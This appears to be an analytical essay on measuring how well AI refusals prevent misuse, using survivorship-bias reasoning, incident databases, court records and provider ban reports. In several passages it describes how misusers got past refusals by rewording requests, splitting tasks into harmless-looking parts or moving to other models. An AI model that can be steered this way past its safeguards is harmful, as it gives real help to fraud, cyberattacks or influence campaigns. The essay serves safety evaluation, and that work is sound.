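# Estimating How Well AI Refusals Work When Only Successful Misuse Is Recorded

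## Why a count of successful misuse cannot show how well refusals work

A refusal is a decision by an AI model, or by the software around it, not to give the help a person has requested. AI companies rely on refusals to keep their products from helping people commit fraud, break into computers or build weapons. Measuring how well refusals work means estimating the harm they prevented, but almost all the public evidence is about harm that occurred. Journalists, researchers and companies write up cases in which someone got help from an AI model and used it. These accounts rarely include people who gave up after a model refused them, and people who never asked leave no case to report.

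This makes a list of misuse cases easy to misread. Forty cases do not show that refusals are failing, as a critic might conclude, or that they work very well, as a company might conclude after comparing the forty with its millions of users.

### How a system stops a request

In the simplest case, developers train the model itself to decline certain requests, so a person who asks for working ransomware gets a short refusal.

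A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put around Claude Fable 5. Anthropic added them because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. When the biology classifier blocks something, Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, answers instead. This is called a fallback. It makes successful misuse harder to count because the person still receives some help, and whether the system has stopped them depends on whether the weaker answer is good enough for their purpose.

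Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with a classifier that caught almost every biology question, including harmless ones. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If the new version still catches what it should, as Anthropic says it generally does, most of the earlier blocks were false refusals (refusals of legitimate requests). The number of blocks is therefore a poor guide to how many people were attempting misuse.

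An account ban applies to a person rather than a single request. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had banned accounts after several attempts at biological research that could have aided weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. A ban is not strictly a refusal, and it may come after the model has answered some requests. But if it comes before the person has what they need, it stops them just as a refusal would.

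### From intention to public record

A hypothetical man wants to empty strangers' bank accounts and thinks an AI model could build the fake bank website he needs. He may never ask because he expects a refusal (deterrence). If he does ask, the model answers or refuses. After a refusal, he can reword the request, drop the idea, or seek the same help from another model or a criminal supplier (displacement). Even if he gets the website, he may lose his nerve or fail to attract any victims. There is a harm to record only if he succeeds.

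*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from a harm to a dataset as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise the part AI played, make a record that survives, and report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The fake bank website would probably fail at the second filter, because its victims have no way of knowing that AI wrote it.

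| Stage | Who can see it | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wants help | The person alone | None |
| Asks a model | The provider, in its telemetry (the records its systems keep) | None |
| Gets an answer or a refusal | The provider | None, unless the provider publishes the case |
| Retries, goes elsewhere or gives up | The provider, while the person stays on the same account | None, with the same exception |
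| Does harm | Victims, perhaps a bank or the police | Sometimes, often with no mention of AI |
| Enters a record | Anyone | Yes |

The middle rows have a narrow exception, since the public does learn about a few people whom a provider stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so nobody could work out from them how many ordinary attempts failed.

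### Two worlds with the same forty cases

The stages translate into a short identity:

R = N × (1 − b) × h × q

R is the number of recorded successes, which are cases of misuse that led to harm and were entered in a dataset. N is the number of people who try to get help, b is the share of them whom the system stops, h is the share of those helped who go on to do harm, and q is the share of those harms that someone records. Each factor after N is the fraction of cases remaining from the previous stage, so the identity holds by definition.

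The share b refers to attempts, where an attempt is one person's whole effort to get help with one harmful goal, however many requests that takes. Suppose a model refuses 90% of individual harmful requests, and a person makes ten requests, each with an independent chance of refusal. The chance that the model refuses all ten, and so blocks the attempt, is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

Now take two invented worlds, with h = 0.2 and q = 0.5 in both.

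| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| People who try (N) | 8,000 | 500 |
| Share stopped (b) | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| People stopped | 7,600 | 100 |
| People helped | 400 | 400 |
| People who do harm | 80 | 80 |
| Recorded successes (R) | 40 | 40 |

If the people stopped by refusals would otherwise have done harm at the same rate as everyone else, and could not have found help elsewhere, removing refusals would raise harms from 80 to 1,600 in World A and from 80 to 100 in World B. Refusals therefore prevent 1,520 harms in World A and 20 in World B, but the dataset contains forty cases in both.

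More sophisticated analysis of the 40 recorded cases does not help, because N and b affect the count only through the product N × (1 − b), which is 400 in both worlds. The product is also 400 if 400 people try and the system stops nobody, or if 40,000 try and it stops 99% of them. Random variation does not distinguish the two worlds either. If each person independently has the same chance of ending up in the dataset, the count would typically differ from 40 by about 6.3 in World A and 6.1 in World B, and that difference is far too small to detect from one total.

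The case files could also match in both worlds, even if they describe how each person got help. Suppose the 400 people who get through are the same sort of people in both worlds, and the model answers each of them at the first request. Then the files from World A look the same as those from World B, and none mentions a refusal. Some files in real datasets do mention earlier refusals, and an analyst can learn something from those, but only by adding assumptions about the people who are not in the files.

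Better recording would not solve this problem either. Even if q were 1, so that every harm entered the dataset, both worlds would each produce 80 cases.

The forty cases show that at least forty people did harm after getting help, so the refusals do not stop everyone. The cases may also show in detail how those people got past the refusals, which is useful to someone repairing a safeguard. But based on these cases alone, the refusals could have stopped any share of people below 100%.

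Several things can change the count over time, sometimes at once. Mengesha and colleagues recommend trends over absolute numbers because a stable bias distorts a trend less, but they also point out that a raw incident count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. If World A's count falls from 40 to 20, the refusals may have improved from stopping 95% of people to stopping 97.5%. Equally, half as many people may have tried, or journalists may have lost interest and recorded half as many harms. Refusals that discourage people from asking at all also lower the count, because they reduce N while leaving b unchanged.

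### Selection bias and the missing denominator

Calculating a block rate requires knowing how many people attempted misuse, and public data does not include that number. The data is also subject to selection bias, which means that the recorded cases differ systematically from those left out. This bias would distort the picture even if the number of people who tried were known.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. Of the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action, 81 (24%) involved real harm. This share mostly reflects the mix of records in the registry, not a failure rate, because research demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities almost never involve harm, while attacks in the wild and spontaneous failures usually do.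 Kumar and colleagues have no count of deployed systems to divide by, and they say the registry cannot support estimates of how well controls work. They left the outcomes of safety controls out of their statistics because their sources covered them too thinly.

Selection bias can make refusals look less effective than they are. Suppose that 800 of World A's 8,000 people are experienced criminals and 7,200 are beginners. The system stops 480 of the experienced criminals, leaving 320, and stops all but 80 of the beginners, so the total helped is still 400. If both groups then do harm and enter the record at the same rates, 32 of the forty recorded cases involve experienced criminals, although they made up only a tenth of those who tried. An analyst reading the files would see mostly experienced criminals who had little trouble with the safeguards, and might well conclude that refusals do little,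 because the files omit the 7,120 beginners whom the system stopped.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024) raise this problem for research on malicious use generally in *The PPOu Framework*. They argue that many malicious uses probably go undetected, and that any analysis of the detected ones will be biased if the undetected ones differ systematically from them. They do not think that simply collecting more data would reliably fix this. It would not in the invented example, because a larger set of successes would have the same four-to-one tilt towards experienced criminals.

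### What Wald knew about the missing aircraft

The classic case of reasoning from a sample filtered by outcome is the study of damaged aircraft by Abraham Wald, a statistician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. In the popular story, officers want to armour the parts of returning bombers that have the most holes, and Wald tells them to armour the engines, where holes are scarce, because planes hit there did not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the dramatic parts, and Wald's memoranda contain no advice on armour. But a colleague, W. Allen Wallis, later wrote that the military had leaned towards protecting the most-hit parts, so the core of the story seems sound.

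The mathematics is more useful than the anecdote. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a posthumous reprint of the memoranda, works through an example in which 400 planes set out and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Assume that enemy fire caused every loss and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability, s. Wald then imagined the enemy firing dummy bullets, so that every plane would come home. Of the planes that dummies would have hit exactly once, a fraction s would have survived real bullets, and those are the 32. There must therefore have been 32/s of them. The same reasoning gives 20/s² planes with two hits, and so on. Together they make up all the planes that were not among the 320 without a hit, which is 80:

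32/s + 20/s² + 4/s³ + 2/s⁴ + 2/s⁵ = 80

The solution is s ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. Wald could calculate this without examining any of the lost planes.

He could do it because he knew how many planes had set out. The same returning planes would give a different s if that number changed. If 460 had set out, the right-hand side would be 140 and s would be about 0.65. If only 380 had set out, s would be 1, meaning the enemy's guns had brought down no planes.

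In the analogy with Wald's study of wartime aircraft losses, refusals correspond to enemy guns and recorded misusers to the planes that returned. Wald could not examine the lost planes, but he knew how many there were. For AI misuse, both the failed attempts and any public count of them are missing, so his equation cannot be solved. The AI case is also harder because a person who meets a refusal can try again or go to another model, while a downed plane cannot fly again. And Wald could reasonably attribute the losses to enemy fire, whereas people abandon criminal plans for many reasons unrelated to refusals.

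Wald also faced a version of the two-worlds problem. Suppose that every hit on the returning planes is in one area. Wald observed that damage to these planes cannot show whether the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal. A misuse dataset with no cases of a certain kind is ambiguous in the same way. Nobody may have asked for that help, or the model may have refused everyone who did. Wald turned to other sources of information. He proposed working out where hits would land from the dispersion of the guns, or by firing dummy bullets at a plane. In another invented example, he used each part's share of the surface area. The engines made up 27% of the area but had only 19% of the hits on returning planes, and from this he estimated that a hit on an engine had a 39% chance of downing the plane, compared with 5% for the fuselage.

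Estimating the effect of refusals also requires outside information, and the order in which an analyst gathers it matters. The analyst first chooses which effect to estimate, because "how well refusals work" can mean several different quantities. The analyst then checks how the known cases entered the dataset and tries to establish what can be learned from the successes alone under stated assumptions. After that, the analyst can estimate the number of unrecorded attempts and, with a provider's cooperation, count refused requests in its logs. Those counts don't show what would have happened without the refusals, so the analyst also needs a separate comparison and evidence on whether people give up, go elsewhere or never try. Because much of this data comes from private conversations, the analyst has to weigh the privacy risks before collecting it. The last step is to combine the numbers, with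 their uncertainty.

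## Deciding which effect of refusals to estimate

When someone says refusals work, they may mean that a model turns down most harmful requests, or that most people who want harmful help never get it. They may also mean that people do less harm after a refusal, or that there is less harm overall. The same safeguard can score very differently on these four measures.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with a fraud. Each person asks up to ten times, stopping once the model answers. The model refuses each request with an independent probability of 90%. Another 500 people want the same help but never ask because they expect a refusal.

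### From requests to attempts

The request block rate is the share of harmful requests that the system refuses:

r = refused harmful requests ÷ all harmful requests

In the example, r is 90%. Developers publish similar figures from their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model's response did not facilitate the harm for 94.67% of harmful test prompts when the model ran without added instructions, and for 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic gives it standing safety instructions. Such scores depend on the choice of prompts and on the grading. In one test, the model declined to name a drug dose but then explained how to make an injection safer, and Anthropic's deliberately strict grading penalised such answers.

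The attempt block rate is the b in the earlier formula for recorded successes:

b = attempts in which the person never gets the help ÷ all attempts

The earlier calculation for ten independent requests generalises to b = r^k, where k is the number of requests a person makes before giving up. That calculation gave a b of about 35%, so 349 of the 1,000 people who ask never get an answer and the other 651 do.

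This formula magnifies small differences in r. If Anthropic's two scores were the chances of refusing each of ten independent requests, 94.67% would give an attempt block rate of 58%, and 99.53% would give 95%.

Real requests vary in their chance of refusal, and their outcomes are not independent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attempts to get AI models to answer 159 harmful prompts. For any single prompt, the chance of at least one success in k tries followed the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on one try. For most of the models, the average of this chance across all the prompts rose much more slowly with k, because some prompts had a tiny p.

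The same thing happens if the chance of refusal varies between people. Suppose the model refuses half of the 1,000 people 80% of the time and the other half every time. The average chance of refusal is still 90%, but after ten requests each, 55% of people have received no help, compared with 35% when everyone has the same 90% chance of refusal.

Other departures from independence lower the attempt block rate. A person who has met a refusal can reword the request, or break the task into parts that look harmless, so the tenth request may have a much better chance than the first. An account ban raises the rate by cutting the series short. Measuring b directly, by following whole attempts, is therefore safer than calculating it from r. Anthropic partly does this in tests where a simulated user steers a long conversation towards harm, and the model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.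 However, each test covers a single conversation, while a real person can continue the attempt in a new one.

### From attempts to harm

Block rates describe what people get out of a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* likewise defines misuse safeguards as measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Block rates do not measure whether refusals reduce harm.

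For the people who meet a refusal, the answer is:

prevented harm among the refused = n × (h₁ − h₀)

Here n is the number of people who meet at least one refusal. The share of them who would have done harm if the model had answered is h₁, and the share who do harm despite the refusal is h₀. People counted in h₀ either get an answer on a later request or find another route. Dividing the reduction in the number who do harm, n × (h₁ − h₀), by n × h₁ gives the proportional fall.

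In the example, 900 people have their first request refused. Suppose 20% of those who get an answer go on to do harm, and 10% of those who never get one do harm by other means. Without refusals, 180 of the 900 would do harm. With refusals, 551 get an answer later, and 110 of them do harm. The other 349 never get one, and 35 of them do harm anyway. The total is 145, so refusals prevent 35 of the 180 harms, or 19%.

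Both shares are hard to obtain. Nobody can observe h₁, because these people were refused, and h₀ depends on where they went afterwards.

The broadest measure covers everyone, including people who never try:

prevented harm across everyone = H(without refusals) − H(with refusals)

H is the total harm in each case. Suppose that 20% of the 500 people who never ask would do harm if they could count on an answer, and that 4% do it now by other means. Deterrence then prevents 80 harms, and refusals reduce total harm by 38%, from 300 to 185.

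So one safeguard has a request block rate of 90% and an attempt block rate of 35%. It reduces harm by 19% among the people it refuses and by 38% overall. About 70% of the harm it prevents (80 of 115) would have come from people who never sent a request and so appear in no log.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. If the least persistent people learn that the model refuses and quit asking, those who still ask are harder to stop, so the attempt block rate falls even though harm has not increased.

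### Choosing the comparison

Both harm formulas compare the actual world with an imagined one, and an analyst has to say which. Take another invented set of totals for one kind of harm:

| Situation | Harms per year |
|---|---|
| No AI models at all | 100 |
| Other companies' models only | 250 |
| Other companies' models plus this one, with refusals | 260 |
| Other companies' models plus this one, without refusals | 300 |

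The refusals prevent 40 harms compared with the same model without them. A developer deciding whether to tighten or loosen a safeguard needs this figure, because the model will be available either way. There are close approximations to the model without refusals. Anthropic's System Card mentions a "helpful-only" version made during training, which has no safeguards. Anthropic also sells one model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. But comparing misuse by the two sets of customers would reveal little about the effect of the safeguards, because applicants for Mythos go through verification and Fable's users do not.

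A comparison with no model at all suits a decision about whether the total risk is acceptable. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out such a calculation for a developer that has promised to keep risk below a threshold. They define uplift as the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

U = R(with safeguards) − R(no assistant)

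Each R is the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the damage a successful attempt causes and by the average chance of success. (Their printed formula for the second term uses the success chance for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake, since they define a separate one.)

Clymer and colleagues estimate how much the safeguards lower the chance of success by converting refusals into lost time. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long that takes. If a beginner needs ten days with an unprotected model to reach a certain chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another thirty, the beginner needs forty days with the protected model to reach the same chance. Experts then estimate how many people would persist that long.

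This includes people who would give up partway, but not people who never start because they expect refusals, since the model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. "Attempt" also has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this field. It means a beginner spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Clymer and colleagues also describe their baseline as the existing level of risk, which already includes whatever help rival models give. In the table, including that help raises the baseline from 100 to 250. The harm with the safeguarded model on the market is 160 higher than the first baseline but only 10 higher than the second.

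The smaller figure is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to release a model into a market that already has similar ones. People who misuse AI do move between products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding actors who appeared to use several models. In tests of Fable 5.1 by the security firm Trajectory Labs, four sessions produced a working cyberattack tool, but in each the testers relied on a weaker second model for critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1's answers added little to what those models already offer.

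If every company uses the comparison with rivals, each can find that its own model adds only a few harms to a market that already has the others, and nobody accounts for the 160 harms that all the models add together. A regulator responsible for the whole market therefore also needs the comparison with no AI.

### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

One real case shows how much the choice of quantity matters. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, after Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister, criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, the user asked for help planning an operation to discredit her. The draft plan had six parts, including negative comments about her and fake complaints from supposed foreign residents. The model refused to advise on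 it, and the user paused.

At the end of October the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what OpenAI says was "clearly the same campaign". The report covered all six topics except Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had launched several hashtags. OpenAI found one of them spreading in small quantities on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, with material that its models did not appear to have produced. The operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, although OpenAI could not verify everything the user wrote.

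The refusal looks like a success at the level of requests, since the model turned down the planning request and OpenAI reports no later help with planning. But an analyst can't calculate a rate, because OpenAI does not say how many requests the user made. The analyst would also have to decide whether a request to polish a report on a harmful campaign is itself harmful.

Whether the refusal blocked the attempt depends on how the analyst defines the goal. If the goal was to get a plan from ChatGPT, the refusal blocked the attempt. If it was to get any help with the campaign, including paperwork, the attempt succeeded as long as ChatGPT edited the report.

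The effect on harm is much less clear. The refusal did not stop the campaign, but it could have delayed it or made it less effective. The campaign drew little attention. The videos OpenAI found on YouTube had single-digit views, and the most-viewed image on Pixiv had 108. This shouldn't be credited to the refusal, because the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, by the user's own account, and low engagement was normal for this unit. By the user's count, it had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got more than 300 shares or comments. A plan from ChatGPT might have improved on that record, but nothing in the case suggests that poor planning was holding the unit back. The refusal most likely prevented little harm.

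The effect of a refusal also depends on how harm is measured. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues for measuring the institution's capacity to run such operations, and says low engagement is "not the point". The user described an organisation that had hundreds of staff and thousands of accounts, and ran AI models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines. One refusal by ChatGPT would barely reduce that capacity.

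We can't estimate the effect of refusals on harm across everyone from a single case, because we don't know how many other people never asked. But this case shows how easily a provider could overestimate its success. OpenAI only learned that the campaign had continued because the user came back to the same service and described it. If the user had stayed away, OpenAI's logs would have contained a refusal and nothing after it, just as they would if the user had dropped the plan.

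Refusing a request can also fail to stop the user from continuing the attempt on the same service. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a malware case in which the models refused direct requests for malicious code from accounts apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminals, but answered requests for component tasks that were harmless in themselves. OpenAI found no evidence that this gave the users abilities unavailable from public sources, so the failure to block them may have added little harm compared with having no model at all.

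### Matching the quantity to the user

Outside researchers usually cannot see a provider's logs, but they can test models themselves, so block rates are the realistic choice for them. They should not present those rates as estimates of prevented harm. Developers and regulators have to make decisions about harm, so they need the quantities that are harder to estimate, even if the resulting estimates are wide ranges.

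| User | Typical decision | Quantity to estimate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whether to tighten or loosen a safeguard | Attempt block rate, then prevented harm among the refused | Same model without refusals |
| Regulator | Whether the risk from a model, or from the whole market, is acceptable | Change in harm across everyone | No AI models, and other available models |
| Outside researcher | Whether one model is harder to misuse than another | Request and attempt block rates in tests | Other available models, given the same tests |

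## Checking how cases entered a misuse dataset

After choosing a quantity to estimate, an analyst has to find out how the cases in a dataset got there. Somebody noticed each case, had a reason to report it and fitted it to a set of rules. Any of these steps can favour people who got help from an AI model over people whom the model refused. An audit works through five questions:

1. Who could have noticed the case? The victim of a fake bank website can notice the theft, but only the provider can notice a request that its model refused.
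2. Why did they report it? A journalist wants a story and a company may want to show that it catches criminals, while a fraud victim may be too embarrassed to tell anyone.
3. What does a case need in order to qualify? It might need proof of harm, a banned account or a written court opinion.
4. Which cases dropped out because nobody knew enough about them?
5. Which way does each of these answers push the estimate?

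Some invented numbers show how to approach the last question. Suppose a model refuses 900 would-be fraudsters and helps 100, so the true attempt block rate is 90%. If a refused person has a 2% chance of entering the dataset and a helped person has a 20% chance, the dataset will contain about 18 refused people and 20 helped ones. An analyst who took it at face value would put the block rate at 47%. In general:

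recorded refused ÷ recorded helped = (actual refused ÷ actual helped) × (c_R ÷ c_H)

Here c_R is the chance that a refused person enters the dataset, and c_H is the chance that a helped person does. The analyst will rarely know either number, but can often learn from an audit which is larger, and that is enough to determine the direction of the error.

### Incident databases built from news

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI, drawn mainly from news articles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in it in 2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they happen to read. A case therefore usually enters the database only if a journalist writes about it and someone from this fairly small group sees the article and submits it. This favors dramatic, novel, English-language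 stories in which AI obviously played a part, so an ordinary scam with an AI-written script is unlikely to be included.

Editors accept an event if an AI system played an important part in an alleged harm or near harm, according to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). For a near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the damage, and a built-in safeguard that worked as designed usually doesn't count. For example, editors can include a case where a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, but normally not one where the voice-cloning tool refuses the scammer's request. Atherton and McGregor also warn editors against treating every blocked probe of a system as a near harm.

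This rule makes sense for a database of harms, but it removes almost every case in which a refusal worked, so c_R in the formula above is close to zero. People who were refused appear in the database mainly when they later find help elsewhere and cause harm, so the AIID is not a sound basis for calculating a block rate.

The rule on causation creates a different error. Editors leave a case out if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This removes cases in which a refusal would have prevented little harm, so the recorded cases will tend to exaggerate how much harm a refusal prevents. The test also compares the event with a world in which the criminal had no such system, but when one model refuses, the others are still available. A voice-cloning scam therefore passes the test even if the scammer could have got the same clone from three other companies.

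Even the accepted cases often lack the details that a study of refusals needs. Editors name a model's developer only if the source does. Incident reports rarely specify which models criminals used or how existing defences performed, according to *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. An analyst who keeps only the cases with a named model will probably end up with well-known products and unusually well-investigated crimes.

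Entries also differ in how much they cover. Editors can record a coordinated campaign as one incident and may give a single event within it a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,000 and 110,000 instances, nearly all from two entries about wider patterns. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a similar database that gathers news automatically. There, the researchers found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

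A popular offshoot of the AIID, a tracker from MIT, uses a language model to classify AIID reports by severity of harm and possible causes, and users can filter for malicious actors. According to MIT, the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. That is reassuring about the labels, but it doesn't show which events are missing. MIT warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable and asks users to treat trends as indicative. If the tracker and the AIID both show fraud rising, that counts as only one piece of evidence because both rely on the same reports.

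### Court and police records

Court records may seem more reliable because courts require evidence. For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched for US federal court opinions that used the term "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages. They found 727 and kept the 559 in which AI was central to the dispute.

Very few of these opinions concern the kind of misuse that refusals are meant to stop. The largest group, with 217 opinions, is about AI in the legal process, often because someone filed a document with AI-generated errors. Another 135 are about intellectual property. Only 38 are labeled "harmful conduct", and these include a negligence claim against a railway that used AI to monitor its tracks. A case about robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice is listed under consumer protection instead. An analyst looking for misuse cases would have to reread the opinions,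 because the topic labels are based on legal claims rather than on what the person did with the AI.

A case produces a judicial opinion only if it has an identifiable defendant, the claim fits an existing law, and the dispute lasts long enough for a judge to write one. Yu and Hutson point out that civil courts usually require a concrete injury, so near misses are unlikely to reach them. They also compared the opinions with the AIID and found that disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence operations made up 8.5% of the database's incidents but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. For estimating refusals, the civil record has the same bias as the news record, because people whom a model stopped have injured nobody and so no one sues them.

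Criminal cases are more promising, because people can be charged with attempts and conspiracies. Prosecutors may also have the suspect's conversations with a chatbot, including any refusals, which a news report normally lacks. But TechSpot reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in only 12 public court cases, civil and criminal, over two years. Investigators usually obtain these logs by searching a phone or serving a subpoena, so someone must already be under suspicion. A person who gave up after one refusal and did nothing else would rarely come under suspicion.

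Terrorism researchers have built collections that include plots as well as completed attacks. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, use their own database of cases in which AI had a role in the planning. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, keeps a tracker of more than 30 public cases that involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body. The tracker covers cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", so a plotter whom every model turned away would not qualify, although one who got help from a second model after the first refused would. These collections therefore don't require that harm occurred, but they more or less require that the person got help. Broekaert and Webber describe a notable rise in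 such cases during 2025. Some of the rise could reflect police learning to look for chatbot logs, which would uncover more cases even if plotters' habits stayed the same.

Police data can be even cruder. *Generative AI* (2026), a freedom-of-information reply from the Police Service of Northern Ireland, counts 48 entries that staff found by searching the force's call-management software for key text. This search finds a call only if someone typed the right words. It would miss a victim of an AI-built bank website who reported only a theft, and it could pick up a caller who mentioned AI for some other reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic data on how often AI-enabled crimes occur as "limited".

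### Reports from AI providers

Provider reports include some refused requests as well as successful misuse. For example, an OpenAI report described a ChatGPT user who wanted to discredit Japan's prime minister, even though the model had refused to plan the operation. Whether a case enters these reports depends mainly on whether the provider detected it, because a provider cannot describe misuse that it never noticed.

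The largest recent example is a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the techniques that hackers use. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the harm they requested, and the actual or potential impact. The dataset does not require successful harm, and because the parts of the score are added rather than multiplied, an account can score well above zero without any known victim.

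The 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic investigated and banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because they knew enough about each one to identify its techniques. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Someone who asks for ransomware, is refused and never returns leaves at most one or two techniques to identify, and Anthropic may not ban them at all. Selecting accounts this way therefore probably favours people who got a good deal of help, or who at least kept trying.

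Detection can also make refusals look more effective than they are. If the same safety classifier both blocks a request and alerts the company, refused people are easier to detect than people who slipped past it. Suppose a refused person has a 10% chance of entering the dataset and a helped person has a 2% chance. The 900 refused fraudsters and 100 helped ones from the earlier example would then produce a dataset of about 90 refused people and two helped ones, which suggests a block rate of 98% when the true rate is 90%. An analyst using provider data therefore can't assume that the bias makes refusals look weak. The direction of the bias depends on how the company found the accounts and how much it needed to know before including them.

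Anthropic's September 2026 report has a stricter filter, since the company picked its most notable and novel cases. Selecting for novelty leaves out repetition, so another routine scam has little chance of appearing, however common such scams are. This selection affects any count within the report. For instance, Anthropic notes that AI directly carried out or coordinated a majority of the cyber operations it describes, but these are the most striking operations, and the share for all malicious cyber activity could be far lower.

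Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), none of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. Like the undamaged engines in Wald's data, this absence has more than one possible explanation, so it doesn't by itself show that the safeguards worked. They may well deserve some credit, but the same absence could arise if few of the people concerned had access to those models, if the models were available for only part of the period, or if misuse of them was harder to detect.

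### A rise from 33% to 56%

In the 832-account study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. A critic could easily take this as evidence that Claude's refusals were getting worse at stopping dangerous people.

The rise is too large to be chance. Assuming the accounts were split evenly between the two periods, the difference of 22.6 percentage points is nearly seven times its standard error. But the rise has at least five possible explanations, with very different implications for refusals.

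| Explanation | How it would raise the share | Anthropic's position | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous use | People ask for more help inside networks they have already broken into | Its main explanation | Number of accounts at each risk level in each half-year |
| Better detection | Investigators catch serious actors whom they would have missed before | Concedes that this may have contributed | Results of running the newer detection tools on the older logs |
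| Refusals remove simpler cases | Beginners leave before they do enough to earn a ban or a detailed record | Does not discuss it | Refusals and later activity, by risk level, before and after each change in safeguards |
| Changed selection | Investigators learn more about serious cases, so more of these meet the detail requirement | Discloses the requirement, but not whether its effect changed | Number and approximate risk of the banned accounts left out in each half-year |
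| Changed scoring | Updated safety classifiers, which feed into the score, rate the same behaviour as riskier | Does not discuss it | New scores for both periods from one fixed version of the system |

The explanation involving refusals is the awkward one for the critic, because it turns the conclusion around. Here are two invented versions of the second half-year, both starting from 400 accounts in the first:

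| | First half | Second half: more serious actors | Second half: fewer simple cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium risk or higher | 134 | 340 | 134 |
| Low risk | 266 | 266 | 105 |
| Share at medium risk or higher | 33.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |

In the middle column, the number of serious actors has grown about two and a half times. In the last column, that number hasn't changed, but about 60% of the low-risk accounts have disappeared. If this happened because refusals turned beginners away early, the share rose because the safeguards improved.

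Guru and colleagues found that use of Claude for account discovery (finding valid accounts inside a compromised network) rose by 8.9%, while its use for developing malware and other attack tools fell by 12% and for phishing by 8.6%. They take this as a sign that people are using AI deeper into their attacks. It may be, but the mix would shift in the same direction if people who only wanted malware or phishing emails dropped out of the data. The median number of techniques was 16 in both periods, which is evidence against the idea that the later accounts simply had longer records, but only mild evidence, because the number of techniques correlates weakly with the risk score (0.27).

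The refusal explanation has some support. Guru and colleagues mention that Anthropic has introduced safeguards on its most capable models that block prohibited cyber requests, such as requests for ransomware, in real time, but they don't say when. If the safeguards arrived after March 2026, they cannot explain a change that had ended by then, although the models' own refusals might have become stricter in the meantime.

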